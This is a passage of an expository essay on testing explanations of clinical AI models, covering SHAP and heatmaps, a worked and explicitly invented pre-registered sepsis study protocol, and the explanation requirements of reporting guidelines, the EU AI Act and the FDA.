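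None of these designs carries over easily to large language models, which have billions of parameters and generate free text. Summing a short list of terms cannot produce a paragraph of medical advice. Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to identify which parts of such networks produce particular behaviours, but this explains an opaque model without making it simpler.

A hospital could use the language model only to extract facts from a patient's notes, such as whether she has asthma, and let an interpretable model calculate the risk. Staff could check each fact against the notes, but the language model might still miss something important. This arrangement also would not help with open-ended tasks such as recommending treatment.

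### Finding faults during development

Some critics of post-hoc explanations would still let developers use them. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people to understand a model's general behaviour, but not to judge a single prediction. Hackstadt would also keep them to audit the whole model.

Developers are better placed than clinicians to use explanations because they can examine many cases and then run experiments. Suppose a chest X-ray model relies on a label in the corner of 5% of images. A radiologist who sees ten heatmaps during a shift has about a 60% chance of seeing none that highlight the label (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A developer who looks at 200 would expect to see about ten that do, and could then cover the labels and measure whether the predictions change. A false alarm would waste an afternoon of the developer's time, but it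 might lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis.

Image models learn shortcuts like this. Grote describes models for detecting Covid-19 that relied on text markers, the edges of X-rays and the position of patients' shoulders, and considers heatmaps very useful for spotting such glaring faults. Rudin describes a pneumonia model that responded to the word "portable" on X-rays, which referred to the equipment. Rudin generally opposes post-hoc explanations, but thinks that even a post-hoc explanation of a black box would have revealed this problem.

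Explanations can also miss faults. Nicolson and colleagues mention research in which explanations were ineffective at finding spurious correlations. A suspicious heatmap is therefore a good reason to investigate, but sensible heatmaps do not show that the model is free of faults.

Cinà and colleagues would give explanations to doctors as well as developers. They argue that a doctor who sees that a prediction depended on glucose and body mass index understands those inputs and can report a combination that makes no sense. A highlighted kidney on a scan is less informative, because the doctor cannot tell whether the model recognized a kidney or something else in the same place. Their suggestion is sensible for tables, if someone at the hospital collects and investigates the reports. Relying on it to protect each patient would be unwise, since heatmaps did little to help clinicians resist the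 biased models in the respiratory failure experiment.

### Choosing a remedy

Validation and impact studies are the best way to decide whether a hospital should use a model at all, because neither a readable formula nor a SHAP chart can establish that patients do better. But people who would rely on validation alone still have to show that hospitals can detect a failing model before it harms many patients. They also need a way to catch patterns like the asthma rule, which validation can miss because they improve a model's test results.

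An interpretable model is the better choice when staff need to check, adjust or repair the calculation. When predicting a risk from a few dozen laboratory values, researchers should normally try to build an interpretable model first, and choose an opaque one only if its extra accuracy would make a difference to patients. Supporters of interpretable models still need trials showing that clinicians make better decisions with them than with equally well validated opaque models. For images, they also need direct comparisons between interpretable models and the best unrestricted networks.

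When an opaque model is hard to avoid, post-hoc explanations are easiest to defend as a tool for finding faults. Researchers could test whether they help by planting faults in models, such as a label that gives away the diagnosis, and counting how many developers find with and without explanations. If the explanations made no difference, developers would do better to spend the time on other checks.

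## Writing the test of an explanation into the study protocol

Researchers who keep a post-hoc explanation can decide before they see it what it should do and which result would make them drop it. Pre-specification means writing down the analysis, measures and passing thresholds before seeing the results. Without it, researchers can treat a SHAP ranking that agrees with the textbook as confirmation and one that disagrees as a discovery, as happened in the *E. coli* and arthritis studies.

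Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a five-point checklist that such a plan could follow. A paper should define precisely what its explanation is meant to achieve, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness with more than a convincing picture, describe a concrete use, and evaluate the explanation in that setting with the people concerned. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a single paper may not do all five. A paper that claims only that SHAP helps clinicians trust its model fails the first point, because the claim specifies no decision and no result that would count against it.

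An invented protocol for the emergency department's sepsis model shows how a team could cover all five points. Its hospital, numbers and pass marks are made up.

### The user, the decision and the room for improvement

The user in this protocol is an emergency nurse who has to decide whether to call a doctor now for a patient with signs of infection or reassess the patient in an hour. The model advises a call when its predicted risk is 20% or higher, as it is for the 68-year-old woman. The team wants the bar chart to help nurses reject this advice when it is wrong, because in earlier experiments explanations often made people accept good and bad advice alike. The team claims that nurses who see only the risk reject 50% of wrong advice and that nurses who also see the chart reject 65%.

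*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) argues that explanations are valuable only insofar as they improve someone's decisions. It proposes that researchers first define the decision: the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a score for each combination of action and state. In the sepsis protocol, a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A hospital that considers a missed case worse than a needless call could score the missed case lower.

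With the decision defined, the team can calculate how much any explanation could help before making one:

theoretic value = R(data) − R(none)

- R(none) is the average score of the best single choice for all patients, made by someone who knows only how common sepsis is.
- R(data) is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who also has each patient's data and uses them as well as possible.

Suppose 30 of 100 patients with signs of infection develop sepsis. Never calling a doctor would be right for 70 of them. Suppose the data can separate the patients into a group of 40, 27 of whom develop sepsis, and a group of 60, 3 of whom do. Calling a doctor for the first group but not the second would be right for 27 + 57 = 84 patients. That is 14 more than never calling, so the theoretic value is 14 per 100.

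Nurses already get some of that value without a chart. If the model's advice is right for 80 of 100 patients, and nurses accept 85% of the right advice and reject half of the wrong advice, they decide correctly for 68 + 10 = 78. The ideal decision-maker is right for 84, so a chart could add at most 6 correct decisions. Raising the rejection of wrong advice from 50% to 65% would add 3, so the plan is ambitious but possible. If the ideal decision-maker had been right for only 79, a chart could have added at most 1, and the team could have cancelled the user study.

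Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated from the patient's data and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who already has both. It can help only people who miss something in the data. The ceiling of 84 may be too low if nurses know something that isn't in the model's data, such as that the patient had chemotherapy last week. In that case, the researchers suggest adding people's own decisions to the data used to calculate the ceiling.

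They checked their approach on an earlier experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's unaided decisions already reflected, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Running the calculation before the experiment would have predicted this poor result.

In a blog post about this work, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends checking both kinds of room for improvement before running a study with people, then judging the result against the ceiling. Some readers objected that explanations have other purposes. One pointed out that a radiologist who can be held responsible for a decision may want to review how the model reached its output, even if the decisions become less accurate. This is a fair objection to using accuracy as the only goal,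 but a study still has to state its goal. A hospital that wants charts for accountability could test whether doctors can correctly state what a prediction depended on.

### Fixing the method and its settings

Next, the team chooses which of the many possible charts to make. The protocol specifies SHAP with independent filling, because the chart should describe this particular model. The reference dataset is 1,000 patients drawn at random from all adults who came to the department in the previous year. The team will also draw at random any patients whose charts appear in the paper, and will include some for whom the model was wrong.

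Some settings cannot be chosen until the model exists, so *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) uses two forms. Researchers complete the first before training any model. It covers the research question, the outcome, the inputs, the training and test data, any changes to the data, the measures of success and the models for comparison. They complete the second after choosing the final model but before testing it. It records the method and its settings, any earlier access to the test data, further planned analyses, and changes to the first form.

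The flexibility these forms are meant to limit can be large. Hofman and colleagues describe earlier work on predicting how widely social media posts would spread. Predictions of whether a post would get at least ten reposts were close to 100% accurate, because few posts do. Predictions of the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

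Neither form has a question about explanations. In the worked example, a model of who survived the *Titanic*, input importance appears only as a possible extra analysis. The sepsis team would therefore add its own questions. The first form would cover the user, the decision, the explanation method and the pass marks. The second would cover the software version, the random seed and the exact list of inputs.

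Hofman and colleagues tried the forms with six PhD students in 90-minute sessions that also included an introduction and an interview. Each student planned and built a model predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to commit to particular variables or ways of preparing the data. One student planned to replace missing answers with the mean, later decided that the most common answer would be better, and kept to the plan anyway. This is a drawback of planning early, but outside the experiment the student could have made the change and recorded it on the second form. A trial with six students can identify confusing questions, but it cannot show that the forms make research more reliable.

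### Measures and pass marks

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes four criteria for explanations in medical devices: consistency (whether similar inputs get similar explanations, also called stability), plausibility, fidelity (also called faithfulness) and usefulness. It recommends testing them in this order because researchers can test the first three on existing data, and a method that fails any of them needs no study with clinicians.

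The researchers, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, tried the first three criteria on two heatmap methods for a model that finds lesions in mammograms. They used 150 synthetic images, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. Both methods' heatmaps changed noticeably when the radiation dose changed or the image was rotated, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. One method, Ablation CAM, marked the lesions and reflected the model better than the other. The researchers did not test usefulness, so the better heatmaps might still not help a radiologist.

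Requiring a method to be plausible before testing its faithfulness could lead researchers to discard explanations that reveal a bad model, such as a chart that correctly shows that the model relies most on whether a lactate test was ordered. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that an implausible heatmap can accurately reflect a flawed model. The sepsis protocol therefore records plausibility without a pass mark. If two emergency doctors find the ranking odd but the chart proves faithful, the team has to investigate the model.

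Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, recommend similar tests of stability and faithfulness before any clinical evaluation, but emphasize that these tests do not replace user studies. They also recommend checking calibration, which matters for the chart because SHAP divides up the predicted risk. If only 15% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% develop sepsis, nurses should not use that prediction, even if the chart explains it faithfully.

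The sepsis team will run the computer tests on 500 patients who arrive after it has registered the plan.

| Test | Procedure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Change each measurement by no more than its normal laboratory error | The largest bar belongs to the same input for at least 90% of patients |
| Faithfulness | Replace the input with the largest bar by values from the reference patients, then do the same for another input chosen at random | Replacing the first input changes the predicted risk more for at least 80% of patients |
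| Randomized model | Retrain the model on shuffled outcomes and make new charts | The average rank correlation with the original charts is below 0.3 |
| Planted clue | Train a copy of the model to rely on a meaningless input | That input is among the top three bars for at least 90% of the patients whose risk it clearly affects |
| Usefulness | Compare nurses who see the chart with nurses who see only the risk | Nurses with the chart reject significantly more wrong advice and make more correct decisions overall |

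The team needs only a test that fits its own claim, which is that the chart shows what this model's prediction depends on. Such a test is enough even if faithfulness has no agreed measure and, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, one method can pass some tests and fail others.

Researchers also disagree about whether faithfulness matters if an explanation helps people decide better. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it necessary in most cases, while Guo and colleagues consider it neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people. A hospital interested only in better decisions could reasonably skip the faithfulness test. The sepsis team keeps it because the chart will appear under the heading "Reasons for this prediction", and nurses will take that literally.

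Another objection is that researchers can choose pass marks that almost any chart would meet. Lago and colleagues set none and leave researchers to justify their own for each application. One way is to work out what a worthless chart would score. If SHAP put the bars in random order, the input with the largest bar would win the faithfulness comparison for about 50% of patients, so a pass mark of 55% would be far too low. The protocol also requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 80%. A result of 82% in 500 patients would fail, because its interval runs from about 79% to 85%. People who gain nothing from a pass, such as the hospital's patient safety staff, should approve the pass marks.

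### Controls with a known answer

SHAP and the faithfulness test both replace inputs with values from reference patients, so they share an assumption, and the test could miss errors that this assumption causes in SHAP's explanations. Controls with a known answer provide a separate check.

The randomized model is the simplest control, although passing it is only weak evidence of faithfulness. Lago and colleagues describe another, in which researchers apply the explanation method to a transparent model, such as a decision tree, and compare the explanation with the model's actual rule. This is a good check on the software and settings, but a method that works on a small tree may not work on the sepsis model.

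A planted clue tests the method on a model closer to the real one. In a copy of the training data, the team adds a made-up check-in desk number to each patient's record. It assigns desk 1 to 90% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of the others, then trains a copy of the model on this data. Switching a patient's desk number shows how much the copy relies on it for that patient. Wherever the switch changes the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points, the desk number should have one of the three largest bars in that patient's chart. If it doesn't, the chart could also miss a real shortcut, such as a test order. The team should also train another copy with desk numbers assigned at random and check that the charts don't highlight them.

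Schirris and colleagues used deliberately wrong explanations as controls in their study of tumour images. They told GPT-4o that the cancer model gave high scores to images containing camels and low scores to images containing cows. As expected, GPT-4o then predicted the scores little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55. A correct one-line explanation gave 0.62, and the same explanation with its directions reversed gave 0.38. For the 29 images with the most extreme scores, the correct explanation gave 0.77 and the reversed one 0.11. GPT-4o's predictions therefore depended on the explanations it received. Without these controls, the tie between the detailed explanation and the one-line version might have meant only that neither affected its predictions.

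Studies with people need a placebo explanation, but Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lack one. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a placebo-controlled experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps of the words that influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while heatmaps of random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Most of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with what the heatmaps showed about the model. If the study had compared the heatmaps only with no heatmap, researchers would have attributed all 10 points to the explanation method.

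The sepsis protocol includes a third group of nurses, who see charts with the usual bars assigned to inputs at random. The nurses work on past cases, so the false charts can't harm a patient, and the team explains the deception afterwards.

### How many nurses the study needs

The number of nurses depends on how many decisions the team needs in each group. For two percentages, the standard formula is

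n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

- n is the number of independent decisions in each group.
- z₁ is 1.96, which corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%. If the chart made no difference, the study would find a significant difference in one direction or the other 5% of the time.
- z₂ is 0.84, which corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.
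- p₁ is the share of wrong advice that nurses reject without the chart, 0.50.
- p₂ is the share the team hopes they reject with it, 0.65.

The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. The calculation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 167

Ten decisions by one nurse are not independent, because a careful nurse will tend to get most of them right. The design effect allows for this:

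design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

Here m is the number of wrong-advice cases per nurse, which is 10. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in results due to differences between nurses. A nurse's ten decisions would count as ten independent decisions if ρ were 0, but as only one if ρ were 1. At 0.1, each group needs 167 × 1.9 ≈ 317 decisions, or 32 nurses. The two main groups need 64 nurses, and the placebo group brings the total to 96.

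The intraclass correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against published data. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, differences between physicians accounted for 0.60 of a total variance of 4.99 in the statistical model of accuracy, which gives a correlation of about 0.12. The sepsis study would need 35 nurses per group at that value and 47 at 0.2. The X-ray study is an imperfect guide because all of its advice was correct.

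Differences between patient cases were larger, at 1.10 of the 4.99, or about 22%. A hard case affects both groups equally if both see it, but ten cases may not represent all the ways the model can be wrong. The sepsis team therefore assembles 40 cases in which the model's advice is wrong and gives each nurse a random ten. Experts who have not seen the model's advice decide beforehand whether a doctor should have been called.

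The nurses also need cases in which the advice is right, or they could succeed by rejecting everything. *Do as AI say*, a preregistered experiment with physicians, gave each participant six cases with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice, because a system in use would be right more often than wrong. The sepsis study uses 20 cases with accurate advice and 10 with inaccurate advice. A third of the advice is therefore wrong, compared with a fifth in the hospital, which may make nurses more suspicious than usual. Matching the hospital's rate while keeping the 10 inaccurate cases would take 50 cases in total, or two and a half hours per nurse at three minutes a case.

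These extra cases matter for the second half of the usefulness test. Rejecting wrong advice 15 percentage points more often helps 3 of every 100 patients. If the chart also made nurses accept right advice 4 points less often, they would make about 3 more mistakes among the other 80 patients, which would cancel the benefit. The study can't measure such a small loss reliably, because the 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 points in each direction. The protocol therefore requires only that the estimated number of correct decisions rises, and the team has to acknowledge that this does not rule out harm.

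A team needs more participants to detect a smaller improvement. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an exploratory experiment with a fictitious sepsis tool, assumed an effect size of 0.85 and calculated that it needed only 23 people per group. On the usual scale, that effect is 0.85 standard deviations, almost three times the one the sepsis team is looking for. The experiment's groups had between 24 and 45 people, and a study of that size could easily miss a smaller benefit that would still matter to patients.

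If the random charts shown to the placebo group raised the rejection of wrong advice to 60%, the team would need about 280 nurses per group to distinguish that from 65% with the real chart. With 32 per group, it can detect only a large difference between the two charts. The protocol makes this a secondary comparison and requires the team to report its confidence interval.

Thirty cases take a nurse 90 minutes. At $60 an hour, 96 nurses would cost $8,640, and the team would probably have to recruit at several hospitals. This is too much to ask of every paper with a SHAP chart. A team that uses SHAP only to look for errors in its model could stop after the computer tests, provided it does not claim that the chart helps nurses. Moshkovitz and colleagues also suggest substituting automated measures once user studies have shown that they predict how well people do a particular task. That could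 eventually make testing cheaper.

### What happens if the chart fails

A pass mark has little value if the team can keep trying until something passes. A useless chart has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. If the team tests five useless charts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. The sepsis protocol allows one revision after a failed computer test, followed by a new test on data from patients the team has not yet used. It allows no second user study under the same plan.

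The consequences also depend on which test the chart fails. If the largest bar keeps switching between lactate and bicarbonate, the team can use its one revision to combine the two into one bar. If the chart misses the planted clue, the team is not allowed to use it to look for shortcuts. If the chart still fails the faithfulness test after the revision, the team removes it from the nurses' display and from the paper's claims.

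A chart that passes every computer test may still not help the nurses. The hospital would then show the risk without the chart, if the model is accurate enough to use. Developers could keep the chart for finding faults, because the nurses' results are weak evidence of whether it helps with that task. The team has agreed to publish the result whatever it is.

### Registering the plan

Services such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted store a team's plan with its submission date. The team can keep the plan private until it publishes, so registration doesn't have to reveal ideas to competitors. Hofman and colleagues suggest that a dated copy in the project's code repository could also work.

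Many researchers worry that a registered plan will prevent them from exploring the data, and one of the six students thought it would limit creativity. Another worried that it would have ruled out an earlier project that led to important insights, but then realized that the project was exploratory and hadn't needed a plan. Researchers can still run unplanned analyses after registering a plan, and the plan lets readers see which analyses those were.

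Exploration can even improve the plan. One student suggested recording unexpected patterns from the validation stage on the second form, so that researchers could check them in the test data. If Yang and colleagues had noticed while building their model that sedatives, surprisingly, lowered the predicted risk of *E. coli*, they could have registered that direction and checked whether it appeared again in patients whose data they had not yet used.

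Public databases make registration less convincing. The date on a plan shows when the researchers submitted it, but they may have looked at the data earlier, and anyone who has worked with MIMIC may already know some of its patterns. Hofman and colleagues ask researchers to declare earlier access to the test data, but readers have to trust the answer. The sepsis team avoids this problem by registering its plan first and testing the chart on patients who arrive later. Researchers who can use only a public database could ask a colleague at another hospital to run the final test.

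Registration also depends on researchers understanding and following it, and it would be another checkbox if nobody compared the registered plan with the finished paper. After using the forms, three of the six students still described responding to a poor test result in ways that would have reused the test data. Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers can register a poor measure or depart from a plan without anyone noticing, and that registration could become an unreliable sign of quality.

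### Clinical studies that planned such tests

No published clinical study appears to have set a pass mark for the faithfulness of its explanations before seeing the results, although one may exist in a trial registry or under different terminology. Some studies have planned parts of the user test in advance. *Do as AI say* deliberately included wrong advice, but it varied the source and accuracy of the advice, not the explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment that calculated its sample size in advance and randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation, but the participants were not medical experts.

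The closest example is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

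Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Seeing the list of possible diagnoses gave no clear benefit. This is one of the better results for explanations, because it comes from specialists and includes a comparison with the diagnosis alone.

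However, the advice also differed between the groups. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not, so some of the gain may have come from better diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which the diagnoses and explanations were equally right or wrong in all three forms, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this also removed cases in which the support made a larger difference.

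The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors, but their results for wrong advice provide little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with little or no explanation. GPT-4 made only four or five mistakes in each of these formats, too few to show whether reasoning helps physicians reject wrong advice. A follow-up study could give every group the same diagnoses, include more wrong ones, and specify how often physicians reject wrong advice as its main outcome.

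## What guidelines, regulators, journals and funders require and could require

The team behind the sepsis protocol chose to test its chart but could probably have published without testing it. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, point out that randomized trials need a protocol for funding, ethics approval and publication, whereas researchers don't have to register studies of machine-learning prediction models. Rules about explanations are even looser, and some researchers overestimate how strict they are.

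### What the reporting guidelines ask

The main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*). Its 27 items, divided into 52 parts, are the minimum that authors should report. According to *Ten key considerations*, the guide that uses the *E. coli* study as its example, items 12e and 14 require "transparent explanation and fairness evaluation".

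Neither item mentions explanations. Item 12e covers the "measures and plots used (and their rationale) to evaluate model performance", such as calibration. A SHAP chart does not measure performance, and a model that ranks patients badly can still have a tidy SHAP chart. Item 14 covers any approach used to make the model fair. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) adds guidance on both items but does not mention explanations there either. The guide also links SHAP to item 25, "Interpretation", but that item is about interpreting the study's results, not the model. No other item in TRIPOD+AI calls for an explanation of the model.

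Three of the guideline's 34 authors, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, had earlier cautioned against requiring clinical models to be explainable. Their view may have had some influence, but the items also went through two surveys, with 170 and 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting.

TRIPOD+AI covers some of the problems that researchers hope an explanation will reveal. Under the expanded checklist, authors may need to confirm that no input helped to define the outcome. Lei and colleagues could have caught the overlap in their liver injury study this way, without a SHAP chart. Under item 3b, authors should state who will use the model and for what purpose, which a team also has to know before it can test an explanation.

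*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging prediction studies, not a reporting guideline. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, none of which concerns explanations. This is reasonable for a tool that assesses predictions, but its ratings are easy to misread. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review, used PROBAST+AI to rate studies of explainable models. A study in such a review could be rated at low risk of bias even if nobody had tested its explanations.

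CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, comes closer to calling for a test. Under the original 2020 version, authors should report their methods for explainability, such as saliency maps, "and how they were validated". The 2024 update, *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues), kept the same structure. The original item does not define validation, so a team could report that two radiologists had found the heatmaps reasonable.

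DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early studies of decision support in live clinical use. Authors who follow it describe the system's outputs and how they were shown to users, and report how often users agreed with the system. The sepsis team would have to describe its bar chart and report how often nurses overrode the model. The team would not need a comparison group without the chart, so it might never learn whether the chart made a difference.

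FUTURE-AI (2025), an international consensus guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, goes furthest, recommending that developers ask users whether they need explanations and of what kind. Developers should then evaluate the explanations with those users, including whether the explanations are correct and how they affect people. The guideline is voluntary and sets no minimum scores for these evaluations.

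Some specialty reviews now make similar requests. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification, treatment response*, a review of colorectal cancer research, calls for studies to specify the user and the decision in advance and to test whether explanations are faithful and stable. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* recommends judging explanations by whether they are stable and improve clinicians' understanding, not just by how plausible they seem.

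### The EU AI Act and the FDA

The EU AI Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside assessment under EU device law. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the hospital using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems.

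Neither article mentions SHAP or heatmaps, or sets a test of faithfulness. A developer might be able to comply by giving clear instructions about what a 30% risk means and for which patients the model is less accurate. But both articles describe a result, that people can interpret the output. The bar chart has not achieved that result if nurses who use it misread the risk. An assessor could therefore reasonably ask for a study with users, though neither article specifies one.

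These duties do not yet apply to medical device makers. The Act originally set their start date as August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. They also apply only to products, so a team that publishes a model without offering it to hospitals has little reason to think about them.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a plain-language description of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

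The exemption gives developers a commercial reason to add an explanation, because an explanation could help keep a product outside device regulation. An unfaithful chart would defeat the purpose of the condition, because it would show the doctor the wrong basis for the recommendation. The guidance recommends describing validation results, but these cover the recommendations and not the accuracy of the stated reasons for them.

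In 2024, the FDA, with its Canadian and British counterparts, published transparency principles for the machine-learning devices it regulates. The principles encourage developers to communicate a device's logic when it is available, so an opaque device can still be acceptable.

The framework by Lago and colleagues, who are FDA staff, is a research proposal, not agency policy, but it shows what a stricter approach might look like. It includes a card to accompany each explanation method. One half describes the method, its users and task, and the conditions in which it is known to fail. The other half reports results for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. An untested chart would leave obvious gaps on the card.

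### How an untested chart can satisfy a rule

The table compares what each document asks about explanations.

| Document | Must there be an explanation? | Must authors or developers describe it? | Must they test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | No | No specific item | No |
| PROBAST+AI | No | No specific question | No |
| CLAIM (2020 wording) | No | Yes, if they used one | They report how they validated it, by any method |
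| DECIDE-AI | No | Yes, as part of what users saw | No separate test |
| FUTURE-AI | Only if users need one | Yes | Yes, with users, but the guideline is voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Not in a particular form | Yes, where applicable | No specific test |
| FDA guidance on exempt decision support | Clinicians must be able to review the basis | Yes, in plain language | No specific test of the explanation |

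The wording of a rule determines how little a team can do to comply. Suppose a journal requires authors to "report how the model was explained". The sepsis team could comply by writing "We explained the model with SHAP" and adding a chart, even if it had made the chart from the wrong version of the model.

If the journal also asks how the team validated the explanation, the team could add, "Two emergency physicians reviewed the charts and found them clinically coherent," which would show only that the explanation is plausible.

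A stricter rule could require the result of a test that the chart might have failed. The team would have to write something like, "Replacing the input with the largest bar changed the predicted risk more than replacing a random input for 84% of 500 patients (95% confidence interval 81% to 87%). We had set a pass mark of 80%." This would give readers a specific test and pass mark to dispute.

Reviewers already have some grounds to object to untested claims. The expanded TRIPOD+AI checklist includes a warning against interpretation that goes beyond the findings. If a paper concludes that its SHAP chart will support clinical decisions but reports no study of such decisions, a reviewer could cite that guidance and ask the authors to remove the claim.

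Legal rules are probably not the main reason researchers treat explainability as a checkbox. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only three of 34 respondents (8.8%) named regulatory compliance as a goal of their explanations. The sample is small, so the true share among similar people could be about 3% to 23%, and few respondents worked mainly in healthcare. They might also have answered differently if asked about satisfying a journal. Still, the result suggests that journals and funders may have more influence over research papers than a stricter law would.

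### Saying that an explanation is untested

The easiest reform would be to require a sentence in the caption of every untested explanation, such as "We did not test whether this chart reflects the model accurately or helps clinicians." TRIPOD+AI already requires similar statements on other matters. Authors must say where to find the study protocol or that they did not prepare one, give a registration number or say that they did not register the study, and describe any patient involvement or say that there was none.

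Requiring authors to state whether they had tested an explanation would help readers and reviewers of the literature. Brak and colleagues had to leave 43 brain tumour studies unclassified because the papers did not mention explanations. With a required statement, reviewers could count the answers instead of guessing what an omission meant. "Not tested" would be an acceptable answer in exploratory work, so the rule would not force a team to run a study with nurses before publishing an idea.

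The weakness is that authors may paste in the sentence without changing what they do. A limitation that every paper states in the same words tells readers little about any one of them. In *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues read a random sample of 40 papers that used CDC WONDER, a public source of US health data. All 40 used the same statistical method and had essentially identical limitations sections, although their authors were completely different.

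Journals could reduce this problem by making the statement limit what the title and abstract can claim. If the explanation is untested, they could not present it as a benefit to clinicians, so authors who wanted to make that claim would have to test it. An editor could check this in a minute or two by comparing the caption with the abstract.

### Accepting a study before its results exist

In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers have results. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Ordinary registration records a plan without a journal committing to publish the paper.

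A team that finds its chart useless may struggle to publish. Suppose 100 teams test whether their charts help clinicians, and 60 of the charts do. If journals publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, readers see 54 successes and 12 failures, so the charts appear to work 82% of the time instead of 60%. If all 100 studies were registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known, readers would see the true figure, and no team would lose a paper because its chart had failed.

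The best evidence for registered reports comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The choice of topics may explain part of the gap, since many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may prefer this format for ideas they doubt. But a difference of 52 percentage points is hard to explain by topic alone, and it suggests that the format gets many more negative results published.

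The format suits tests of explanations that collect new data, such as nurses' decisions, better than tests on a model built from MIMIC, because the researchers may already know that dataset. Machine-learning teams also change their methods as they work, but Collins and colleagues suggest in their oncology review that a protocol can state which modelling choices are still open.

Registered reports also take time, since reviewers have to approve the plan before the study starts. A researcher who needs a publication this year is unlikely to choose one. The format would therefore mostly help teams that already want to run a good test, and would do little to reduce the number of formulaic studies.

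### Turning formulaic papers away

Editors can reject formulaic papers before sending them to reviewers. Maupin and colleagues recommend doing this more often, and report that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers have become more restrictive about papers that use open health data. Reviewers would then have more time to examine the remaining papers, including the explanations they present.

How well this works depends on how common formulaic papers are. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers based on public datasets, 60 of them formulaic, and its editors reject 80% of the formulaic papers and, by mistake, 10% of the others. They reject 48 formulaic papers and 4 good ones, and the formulaic share of what remains falls from 60% to 25%. If only 10 of the 100 were formulaic, the same editors would reject 8 formulaic papers and 9 good ones. A strict filter therefore makes sense for a dataset that attracts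 many formulaic papers, but could do more harm than good elsewhere.

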